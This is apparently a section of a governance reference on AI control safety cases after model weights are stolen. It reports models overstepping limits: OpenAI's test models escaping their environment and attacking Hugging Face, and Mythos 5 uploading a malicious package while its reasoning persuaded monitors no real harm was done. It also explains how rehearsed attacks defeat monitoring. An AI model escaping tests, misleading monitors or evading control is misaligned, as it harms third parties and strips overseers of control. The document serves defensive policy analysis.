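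The other episode is the contractors' two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned about it only from an outside tip, after the access path had been open for several weeks. The Discord group's access may have been part of the same incident. If the contractors had copied the weights, even a 90-minute response would have come two weeks too late.

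These discoveries came from a competitor's disclosure, preparations for an outside review and a tip, not from routine monitoring. A breach clause can therefore require a new search of old records whenever another developer reports a breach, and give outsiders an easy way to report what they know. Speed also matters. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

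AI monitors used in the search can be misled by the reasoning of the model they are checking. In one of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library while insisting in its written reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic's new offline monitors later caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that it was doing no real harm. If the coding agent may have helped a thief, investigators should not accept its own account of events as an innocent explanation.

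### Presuming theft

A developer that cannot rely on noticing a theft can presume one, either after a set period or by a set attacker.

For a set period, the developer can use the same threshold of about 5%. Suppose that the chance of theft is 5% a year and that the developer notices half of all thefts at once and the rest never. After a year without any sign of theft, the probability that somebody has the weights is

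(5% × 50%) / (95% + 5% × 50%) ≈ 2.6%.

It reaches the threshold after about two years, or about 14 months if the developer notices only one theft in ten. If the developer notices half of thefts but the chance of theft is 20% a year, it reaches the threshold in less than six months. The deployment claim would lapse at that point unless the developer had shown that its control measures hold against someone who has studied a stolen copy.

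A two-year period would seldom have any effect, because developers replace their models sooner. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had moved on to Mythos 5.1 before the end of the year. Restarting the period with each new model would also be a mistake if the models are closely related, since what a thief learns from one may work on the next. However short the period is, a theft on the first day goes unanswered until the period ends.

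The presumption also produces many false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, it is wrong about 19 times out of 20. Each time, the developer has to repeat its red-team exercise and perhaps do without the agent in the meantime. After a few false alarms, employees may well treat the next one as a formality. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms, but the developer would have to accept a risk above its limit or reduce c′.

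A developer can avoid sudden alarms by listing the attackers it can't stop and assuming that they have had the weights from the start. Fortune quotes a commentator, Lindner, who reasoned this way about Mythos Preview, saying that if a random Discord group had got access, it had "already been breached by China". The group's access doesn't establish that China has the weights, because using a model through a contractor's account is much easier than copying its weights. But presuming theft is a reasonable rule for safety cases whenever a developer admits that it has no defence against a particular attacker.

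The European Commission code makes this rule easier to apply because developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. They must consider non-state outsiders, which the code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A reviewer can presume theft by any stronger attacker that the developer's statement leaves out.

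This presumption requires the developer to use stronger control measures from the first day, even though they are unnecessary if no state has stolen the weights. The extra measures seem justified for the coding agent, since its developer believes that at least one intelligence service would make the theft a top priority. They are harder to justify for a model that open-weight models will match in three months. In either case, the developer still needs the ordinary triggers for the attackers it claims to stop.

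### What the law requires

American state laws offer little help here, because they require developers to report weight theft only after somebody has been hurt. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer has 15 days from discovery to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But this shorter deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a theft that has not yet injured anyone.

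New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version was stricter about weights. According to a summary on Mondaq, it treated unauthorised access to them as a reportable event if the access suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The final version has the same condition of death or bodily injury as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

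A developer that has signed the European code must report the exfiltration of weights, including self-exfiltration, even if nobody has been injured. The report is due within five days of the developer becoming aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may instead show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models.

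| Rule | Does it cover weight theft that has injured nobody? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having a reasonable belief in it |
| EU code of practice | Yes, including suspected theft | 5 days from becoming aware |
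| Ortega's proposal | Yes, if it weakens a claim in the case | 24 hours from discovery |

The code also contains something close to a breach clause. Before developers put a model on the market, they must submit a report stating the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, they must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". A breach clause must also require them to stop relying on the old justification in the meantime, which the code doesn't do.

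The state laws may not cover OpenAI's incident of July 2026, in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm on a scale that the incident didn't reach. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

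Arnold and Llerena think the incident may meet some of these conditions but doubt it meets them all. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve their task. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. The higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest condition to prove, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. OpenAI voluntarily published an account five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

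Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether such conditions are met without the information that a report is supposed to produce. They want developers to have to report model theft even if it has harmed nobody, and to report more about models they use only internally. If a full report would interfere with the response, they would accept a simple notice first and the details later. The coding agent's developer can do this without waiting for a new law. Its breach clause can promise to notify the government within 24 hours of any suspected theft and to send a full report after investigating.

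## Responding to theft: pausing, replacing or retraining the deployed model

A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of the weights, because the copy runs on any suitable hardware without contacting the developer. According to PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, a model whose weights have leaked "cannot be decommissioned". A stolen password or cryptographic key, by contrast, is useful only on systems that check it, so the developer can stop it from working by changing the password or revoking the key.

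After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated the internal model mainly responsible, encrypted it and removed researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). Those steps took the model out of use because, as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI still held every copy. After a theft, the same steps would not stop the thief from running the stolen copy.

After a theft, the coding agent's developer can change only which model it runs, what that model may do and how it oversees that model. A theft breaks two of the five conditions behind the control argument: that the developer controls every running copy and that the model is protected from offline study. It casts doubt on the other three: that the oversight is secret, that the model has no contact with outside copies and that the weights have not been tampered with. The table compares the possible responses, with rough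 time estimates for a well-prepared developer.

| Response | What it restores | What it leaves broken | Main cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause all use | No condition, but the developer's copies can't attack | Everything, once the agent restarts | All of the agent's work | Minutes to hours |
| Pause high-access use | No condition, but the worst routes to harm close | Everything, for the use that continues | The agent's most valuable work | Minutes to hours |
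| Check the weights | Confidence that nobody has altered them | The other four conditions | Very little | Hours |
| Switch to a model the thief lacks | Control of every copy and protection from offline study, for the new model | Secrecy of the oversight; contact with the stolen copy | Weaker work, new tests | Days if prepared, otherwise weeks |
| Fine-tune the stolen model | Some protection from offline study | Most of what the theft broke | New tests | Weeks |
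| Train a new model | The same as switching, without the loss of ability | Secrecy of the oversight; contact with the stolen copy | Probably more than $100 million | Months |
| Change the monitors and secret procedures | Secrecy of the oversight; some protection from offline study | Control of every copy; contact with the stolen copy | Engineering, computing power, new tests | Weeks |

### Pausing some or all use

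While the agent is off, the deployment claim is trivially true, because a model that isn't running can't attack anything. But its earlier work may still cause harm. If the thief had a copy for two months before anyone noticed, the developer spent those months checking code the agent wrote with control measures it had tested only against unrehearsed attacks. The developer should check that code again.

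A pause gives the developer time to repair its safety case, but the evidence will still be outdated afterward unless the developer replaces it during the pause.

OpenAI's response to the July incident shows how a partial pause can work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided about each kind of work separately. Safety and alignment work moved to the new, better-protected environments first. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

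OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Nobody stole any weights in that incident, so the investigators knew where the models were.

The coding agent's developer can't copy OpenAI's dividing line exactly, because nearly everything a coding agent does involves running code. It could instead classify a use as high-access if the agent can change training data, control measures or security systems, or can act with an employee's credentials. In low-access use, the agent would read part of the code in an isolated environment and suggest changes, which employees check and carry out. These limits on the agent's permissions protect the developer even if the thief knows all the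 details of the limits. The remaining danger is that an employee accepts a harmful suggestion, so the developer should choose tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Switching to another model

If the thief doesn't have the replacement model, every copy of it is under the developer's control measures and nobody can study it offline. The thief may still know how the oversight works. The stolen copy could also try to exchange information with the replacement, so the developer's safety case has to address that contact.

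The developer has to be sure the thief doesn't also have the replacement model's weights. An intruder who reached one model's weights may have reached others, and the obvious replacement, the developer's previous model, may well have been stored on the same servers. A model whose weights the developer moved offline before the intrusion is a safer choice.

An older model will do worse work, but its safety case may be simpler. If the developer can show that the older model couldn't carry out a serious attack even without monitoring, the safety case can rest on an inability argument, and the thief's knowledge of the monitoring no longer matters.

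The developer could use an open-weight model, although the thief can download it too. The safety case for such a model has to assume from the start that attackers have studied it, so a later theft can't undermine the case. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf as saying that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes". Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", as quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*. The coding agent's developer should therefore test the replacement under the control measures before the agent goes into use. A developer that starts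 looking for a replacement on the day of the theft will probably be without one for weeks.

### Retraining the stolen model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of new data. A developer may be tempted to do this after a theft because it costs little and produces weights that the thief doesn't have. The developer could then technically claim again that every copy of its model is under control.

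This claim would be misleading, because the new model is probably very similar to the stolen one. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and mainly changes the behaviour that the new data exercises. The model's knowledge, habits and reactions to situations that the data doesn't cover are likely to stay much the same. A thief who has found a weakness in the stolen model can therefore expect to find it in many fine-tuned versions too, and can fine-tune their own copy to see which weaknesses persist. If the model was hiding its goals, as a control argument assumes, a short round of retraining may not remove them.

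The shared weaknesses matter even if there are few of them. In the earlier example, 1.5% of unrehearsed attacks and 20% of rehearsed ones got past monitoring and review, which gave a chance of success before capture of about 0.75% and 11%. Suppose that fine-tuning spoils some of the rehearsed attacks, so that they do no better than unrehearsed ones. If it spoils half of them, an average of 10.75% get past, and the chance of success before capture becomes

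5.4% / (89.25% + 5.4%) ≈ 5.7%.

If it spoils nine in ten, the chance is still about 1.7%, more than twice what it was without rehearsal.

Nobody can predict what share of attacks a particular round of fine-tuning will stop, but the developer can measure it. A red team prepares attacks using only the stolen version, and the developer counts how many still work on the fine-tuned one. Without this test, the developer should treat the fine-tuned model as if the thief already had it.

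### Training a new model

A developer can replace the stolen model with one trained from random weights, which need not be any less capable. But training it is expensive, and the thief can use the old model freely in the meantime. If the developer already has a successor in training, it can bring that model forward, which is far quicker than starting after the theft.

Even a new model may not be fully independent of the old one. If the developer uses the same methods and much the same data, the new model may develop similar weaknesses. If it trains on text and code that the stolen model wrote, it may pick up some of that model's tendencies. The thief may also have taken the developer's methods, and with enough computing power could train a model much like the new one and practise attacks on it.

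The developer should start retraining only after it has closed the route the thief used. Otherwise the thief may steal the new weights or interfere with the training.

### Changing the oversight and checking the weights

If the intruder may have read the oversight documentation, the developer can change the oversight so that the documentation is out of date. The developer can retrain or replace the monitor, change what triggers human review and give reviewers new procedures. These changes also make the thief's practice less useful, because the thief rehearsed against the old oversight or a guess at it. Changing the old monitor's settings is not enough, though, because a thief who understands the monitor can probably work out what a slightly stricter version would do.

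OpenAI extended its monitoring after the July incident. It estimated that this monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work.

The developer should remove the intruder before designing new oversight, because an intruder who is still inside can read the new procedures as easily as the old ones. The developer should then do the design work on systems that the intruder never reached, and keep the details of the new oversight out of future training data.

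The developer should first check the weights against their fingerprint from the original tests, because this takes the least work of any response. At a reading speed of one gigabyte per second, the check takes 26 minutes for a model of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3. It is only useful if the intruder couldn't have changed the old fingerprint too, so the developer needs a copy of the fingerprint on a separate system. The monitor's weights need the same check, and so do any backups the developer might restore. If a fingerprint doesn't match, or no trustworthy one exists, the developer has to restore an offline copy or repeat the original tests. The new oversight needs fresh tests in any case.

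### Whether to pause

The main argument for a full pause is that nobody knows the extent of a breach on the first day. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI restarted too early in July. On 5 July, it opened a security incident after its agents had brought down an internal software service. Its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. Within days, the agents had regained internet access, and they went on to attack Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the people leading the July response did not understand its significance.

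Other industries also halt operations before investigating. Ortega notes that the US aviation authority closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001.

The second argument is that the old tests no longer measure the risk. In the earlier example, the risk from the developer's own copies rose to 1% a year after a theft. If that risk is spread evenly over the year, the agent uses up the annual limit of 0.1% in about five weeks. If the thief is certain to attempt a rehearsed attack, the risk is 11% a year and the agent uses up the limit in just over three days. The risk may be lower at first, while the thief is still learning, but that period starts on the day of the theft and may be over by the time the developer notices.

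However, a pause takes away the agent when the developer may need it most, because someone has to search the logs, look for other weaknesses and review months of code. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Greenblatt's point in *In which worlds would AI Control* about getting useful work from a stolen model supports supervised use for chosen tasks, but a developer with a replacement ready doesn't need the stolen model for many of them. Using the agent to investigate its own theft is also awkward, because it may have played a part in it.

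Pausing also gives an advantage to a thief who doesn't pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the world could become less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's argument is about pausing development, which is much more than switching off one agent. Pausing the coding agent for two weeks sets the developer back by at most two weeks, plus the time it takes to restart, because its employees keep working. That delay is small compared with the three months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a similarly narrow pause, in which OpenAI stopped a single unreleased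 model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

Competition still matters for longer pauses. OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted it had no need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the pause could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. Forlini reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace. Coordination would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but it is hard to imagine in the days after one country has stolen model weights from a company in another.

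A full pause is clearly right if the intruder may still be inside, if the weights don't match their fingerprint, or if the agent may have helped the thief. It is also easier to justify when a replacement is ready. Once the developer has closed the intruder's route in and checked the weights, there is a fairly strong case for supervised low-access use, especially if the developer's other systems are under attack. High-access use should wait for new tests. The argument about lost ground is strongest for high-access use, because that is where the agent speeds up research, but a rehearsed attack would also do the most damage there.

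### The coding agent's first three months

If someone offers the coding agent's weights for sale and proves that the copy is genuine, all three claims in the safety case are suspended.

#### The first day

The security officer on duty stops every copy of the agent without waiting for a meeting. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. The coding agent's developer already knows its alarm is real, so it has no reason to wait 30 minutes.

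The developer cuts off the servers that hold the weights, revokes the credentials that gave access to them and preserves the logs. To help search the logs, it runs its previous model from an offline copy in an isolated environment. By noon, it has confirmed that the fingerprints of the agent and its monitor match the ones from the original tests. But it keeps the agent off because nobody knows how the thief got in. Before midnight, it sends the government a short notice of the few facts it has.

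#### The first week

On Wednesday, the investigators find that the intruder used an employee's approved access 40 days earlier and also opened the oversight documentation. They find no sign that the intruder reached the previous model or the successor now in training. The developer closes the access route the intruder used and warns other companies that use the same access software.

The developer also has 40 days of the agent's work to review. It starts with changes to security systems, training data and control measures, where a rehearsed attack would do the most harm. The previous model reviews the work first, and employees check what it flags and a random sample of the rest.

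On Friday, the developer lets the agent resume one kind of work, which is looking for security flaws in the company's software from an isolated environment. Employees confirm each flaw before anyone acts on it. The agent doesn't write the repairs, because a harmful repair would be harder to spot than a false report. It could still sabotage the work by not reporting the worst flaws, so the previous model searches the same software independently.

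#### The first three months

Over the next three weeks, engineers build a new monitor on clean systems, and the developer permanently removes the agent's access to training data and control measures. A red team then gets the stolen weights, the old documentation and as much time as the schedule allows.

The developer needs to bring the risk from its own copies back below 0.1% a year. It estimates that attacks unconnected with the theft contribute 0.05%, and that there is a 9% chance that the thief will attempt a rehearsed attack. In the first round, the red team's attacks succeed before capture 2% of the time. The total is

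0.05% + (9% × 2%) = 0.23%,

so the agent's other permissions stay suspended. The developer revises the monitor, and in the tenth week the red team's success rate falls to 0.5%. The total is now

0.05% + (9% × 0.5%) = 0.095%.

These figures are invented. The result leaves almost no margin, since the total would exceed the limit again if the thief's chance of attempting an attack were 11% rather than 9%. The developer decides to restore the agent's access to ordinary code for one month and then repeat the tests.

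Ten weeks is less slow than it may seem, because OpenAI needed more than five weeks to restart its largest paused training run without a theft to deal with. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments. In one test that recreated conditions from the July incident, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials, and the new model, Astra, did so in none.

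The coding agent's developer should also recreate its own breach, but to test whether the new measures would stop the attack. OpenAI's test measured whether a model would attack, which a control argument already assumes.

At the end of the third month, the successor is ready for its own safety case. Because its training began before the theft, the developer must show from its records that the intruder never interfered with that training. The developer also tests the successor against attacks the red team developed using the stolen model. If the successor passes those tests, it takes over the high-access work and the developer retires the agent. The thief still has the stolen copy, although open-weight models may by now be nearly as capable.

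### A specimen breach clause

Twelve companies had published policies on the risks of their most advanced models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Searches of such policies have found no clause written specifically for stolen weights, though a less prominent document may contain one. The closest wording is in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). If continued operation would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. It may also re-evaluate a model if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk have materially changed. A theft would surely qualify under both provisions, but neither requires xAI to act, and the framework's steps for handling incidents don't mention weights.

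OpenAI is working on another part of such a clause. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans to settle who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service when a model misbehaves. A theft calls for the same decisions.

The following clause for the coding agent is this reference's own draft. No developer has adopted it, and the numbers would differ for other models.

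> This clause applies as soon as we confirm that anyone has copied the weights of the agent or its monitor without permission, or if we suspect a copy and can't find an innocent explanation within 24 hours. The security officer on duty then stops all use of the agent within 30 minutes, and may do so alone. Only the board's safety committee may approve a restart, and nobody responsible for research or products may vote. Low-access use may resume once we have closed the thief's route and confirmed that nobody has altered the weights. Before high-access use resumes, we must also know how the thief got in, match the weights to a fingerprint from before the intrusion, replace every part of the oversight that the thief may know about, and assess possible contact between our copies and the stolen one. A red team with the stolen weights and everything else the thief may have must also have tested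 the new measures, and the estimated risk from our own copies must be at most 0.1% a year. We permanently withdraw the claim that this model has stayed within our systems. We also withdraw any claim about the risk from the model as a whole, and better control of our own copies can't restore it. A fine-tuned version counts as the same model unless tests show that attacks prepared on the stolen one fail against it. We notify the government within 24 hours of first suspecting a theft, even if we know little. We warn other developers about the route as soon as doing so would no longer help the thief, and we publish a summary after the investigation.

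One person can stop the agent, but a committee has to approve restarting it, because a needless stop wastes some hours of work, while a premature restart could cause the catastrophe that the safety case was supposed to rule out. The clause is strict about suspected thefts, so a developer with many false alarms may want to begin by pausing only high-access use.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. A breach clause can become paper safety too if nobody tests it. Before deployment, the developer should hold at least one drill in which an employee reports an invented theft at an inconvenient hour. The drill should measure how long the last copy of the agent keeps running and whether the investigators can do their work with the replacement.

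## Checking published safety arguments for the assumption

Developers rarely publish a safety case like the coding agent's, with the assumption printed next to the risk figure and a breach clause at the end. They publish policies and risk reports, where weight security may be described in an appendix, far from the argument that depends on it. A reviewer can connect the two with six questions:

1. Does the developer state that its argument assumes secure weights?
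2. Which attackers does it claim to stop, and which does it leave out?
3. What evidence does it give that it can stop them?
4. Which claims or risk ratings would fail, or lose their support, if somebody else held the weights?
5. Which events suspend the argument?
6. What must the developer do after such an event?

The reviewer should write "not stated" only where the public text does not address the question, and "redacted" where the developer has removed something, because the missing passage may contain the answer. The notes should also include the document's version and date, since an answer that was right for one version may be wrong for the next. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026.

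Searching for "theft" will miss passages where developers write about "exfiltration", "unauthorized access" or "modified" weights instead. No search will find all the ratings that assume the weights are secure without saying so.

### Where theft appears in Anthropic's policy

In version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic describes the argument that any developer should be able to make once a model has crossed each of four capability thresholds. Theft comes up in three of the four arguments.

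| Threshold | Thieves the argument must cover | Recommended security | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced groups | Roughly SL4 | Not stated |
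| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automated research and development | Teams backed by leading states, and insiders | Roughly SL4 | Not stated |

The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to a control safety case. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage. The developer should argue that these systems will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the argument to combine restrictions and code review, monitoring, tests showing that the systems couldn't sabotage anything unnoticed, and evidence that they are not inclined to try. Neither stolen nor modified weights appear in this row, although both appear in the rows on novel weapons and automated research.

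The omission looks deliberate, and it has an innocent explanation. The row is about sabotage by the model, and other rows of Anthropic's policy deal with crimes a thief could commit with a stolen copy. The policy's changelog supports this reading. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that its threat models for an earlier AI research threshold "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and involve AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. A model that crosses the row's threshold may well have crossed a weapons threshold too, in which case its developer has to address theft anyway.

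The explanation works for the thief's own crimes, but a theft also weakens the monitoring that the row relies on, because the thief can study the model offline. The row also covers AI systems that are directed towards sabotage "deliberately", and altering the weights is one way to do that. The row on known weapons doesn't solve this problem, since it recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft, and a state is best placed to practise against a developer's oversight. A developer could give a model deep access to its systems, follow both recommendations and never ask whether an intelligence service has a copy of the model. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence that requires developers either to show that the argument holds after a theft or to name the attackers they assume will fail to steal the weights.

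The row on automated research has a different problem. Its argument has to cover teams backed by leading states, which Anthropic thinks would probably require security at roughly SL4. But SL4 doesn't cover a leading state's top-priority operations, and such an operation would probably target a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic limits the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so that members of the regime needn't guard their weights against each other. This exception doesn't exclude any attackers yet, because no such regime exists.

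A reviewer should also treat SL4 as a recommendation, not a commitment. Anthropic calls these recommendations ambitious and says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It expects to meet them for known weapons and misaligned AI, but makes no such forecast for the two thresholds that call for SL4, which is consistent with its admission that its protections don't cover nation-states. At the automated research threshold, it plans to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though it accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

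### Evidence that the security works

In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives far better evidence for its monitoring than for its weight security. It reports how often the monitors caught simulated attacks or dangerous actions in more than a dozen test sets, including some where they did badly. For weight security, it names six kinds of attack it has analysed, lists ten controls and mentions general security standards it has "attempted to broadly align" with. The public text contains no results from anyone trying to steal the weights, so readers can't tell how the controls perform against a capable intruder.

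Anthropic may well have such results. In plans from October 2024, which it described as non-binding, it said it would work with outside specialists who simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. It also planned to plant fake model weights that would reveal an intruder. The results of a simulated theft are the most direct evidence a developer can offer for the assumption. Without describing the testers' methods, the developer could publish how many attempts they made, how much time and access they had, and how far they got.

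The August report is also harder to check because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten controls. Under the policy, Anthropic shares the full text with at least 200 employees. It has to arrange a complete external review only if a report is significantly redacted and also covers a model past the automated research threshold. Those reviewers see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must be experts in evaluating dangerous capabilities and propensities, but the criteria don't include expertise in computer security. Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so it should send the pages on weight security to a computer security specialist.

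The other available checks are weaker. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review, which examines whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its security works. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an external review of any risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report and, at minimum, would want it to request one next time.

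METR's work for the April update doesn't provide the missing evidence either, because its staff member attacked the automated monitoring, not the weight security. Anthropic reports that the exercise found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those it already knew about, and says it has since fixed some of them. Such weaknesses make weight security more important, because an attacker with a stolen copy of the weights could practise exploiting them.

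A reviewer should therefore ask what any outside tester was allowed to attack. The scope is easy to misread, even in a careful document. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that a separate exercise had tested one key component of its training monitoring, not the full system.

### Ratings that depend on weight security

The simplest way to find out whether a rating depends on weight security is to check the developer's stated reasons for the rating. The summary of the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers four kinds of risk and lists controls against theft as a reason for only one rating, which is "very low but not negligible" for the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The report describes weight security in its chapter on those weapons and gives the details in an appendix.

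The February ratings for novel weapons and automated research depend mainly on a different argument, that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, lacked the ability to cause the harm. A theft would barely affect this inability argument, provided Anthropic had tested the model as a thief might use it. The fourth rating concerns sabotage by the model. Its summary lists "internal monitoring and security controls" along with alignment audits, but doesn't specify whether "security" includes protecting the weights from people.

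In the April update, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". It examined six routes to harm and graded the reasons for thinking each one unlikely. It explicitly included weight security among those reasons for only one route, self-exfiltration.

| Reason the risk is low | Anthropic's grade | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
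| The model probably wouldn't try to escape | Moderate | Alignment |
| Monitoring of internal use would probably reveal an attempt | Weak | Control |
| An escaped copy could do little major harm | Moderate | Inability |
| Weight security, other barriers and later monitoring would hinder an attempt | Weak | Control |

Weight security is only part of a reason that Anthropic grades as weak, so removing weight security would hardly change the rating. But a control safety case assumes that the model will try to escape, so it can't use the first reason in the table. The only remaining reason graded moderate is that an escaped copy could do little harm.

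Anthropic argues that an escaped model would have to find computing power and money while avoiding detection, which is probably near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. It also suggests that catching the model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. The argument is reasonable for a copy that has to find its own resources, but it doesn't apply to one held by a state, which can supply the hardware and electricity. Anthropic acknowledges that an escaped copy might end up on poorly protected servers from which criminals could steal it, but it doesn't grade that possibility separately.

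The negation test finds further ratings that need secure weights although Anthropic doesn't list them as a reason. One concerns targeted sabotage of safety research. Anthropic gives monitoring a moderate grade here, partly because catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough to set off a search for the rest. Suppose the monitors catch 10% of attempts and the model makes 20 independent ones. The chance of catching at least one is

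1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

An attacker who has practised on a stolen copy may need only one attempt, in which case the chance is 10% at best. The grade is fair as long as nobody has been able to practise.

The list of routes also depends implicitly on the weights staying secure. The February report had eight routes, including sabotage inside other AI developers and inside major governments. In April, Anthropic left out routes based on outside use because it had released Mythos Preview only to selected customers. If a government stole the model and used it in its own ministries and laboratories, both of these routes would become possible again, and Anthropic's monitoring would not cover that use.

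Anthropic adds that its April rating also holds for "absolute" risk, which it defines as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and similar practices. A thief would have the model without the practices, so even this rating, the broadest in the document, does not cover stolen copies.

Anthropic's ratings don't cover some of the harm from a theft. As ai.rud.is points out, offensive hacking is not one of the four threat models in Anthropic's policy, even though hacking incidents drove much of the change in the August report. Hacking is also where a thief's lead over open-weight models lasts longest. A reviewer who adds up the ratings to judge a whole-model claim will miss the harm from hacking.

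### The August argument about self-exfiltration

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more formal structure. Its chapter on misalignment is built on eight main claims, none of which is about people stealing the weights. The chapter describes weight security in an appendix on monitoring. Self-exfiltration comes under sub-claim 5.3, that catastrophic harm from irreversible threats "is likely to be mitigated". This sub-claim is limited to internal use, and to misalignment that is already known or appears only in particular contexts.

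According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic narrows these irreversible threats to self-exfiltration and a lasting unmonitored copy inside the company, then argues that it would catch both and limit the harm. He considers this the core argument for self-exfiltration's low rating.

Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future escapes. Anthropic supports the argument that it would catch them by citing its claim that the list of eight routes to harm is sufficient, which he doesn't accept as a good reason. He also rejects the argument that the harm would be limited after an escape. His example is Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He sees no reason to presume that its escape "would not be quite bad", and he suspects that the argument depends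 partly on Anthropic's high threshold for what counts as catastrophic harm.

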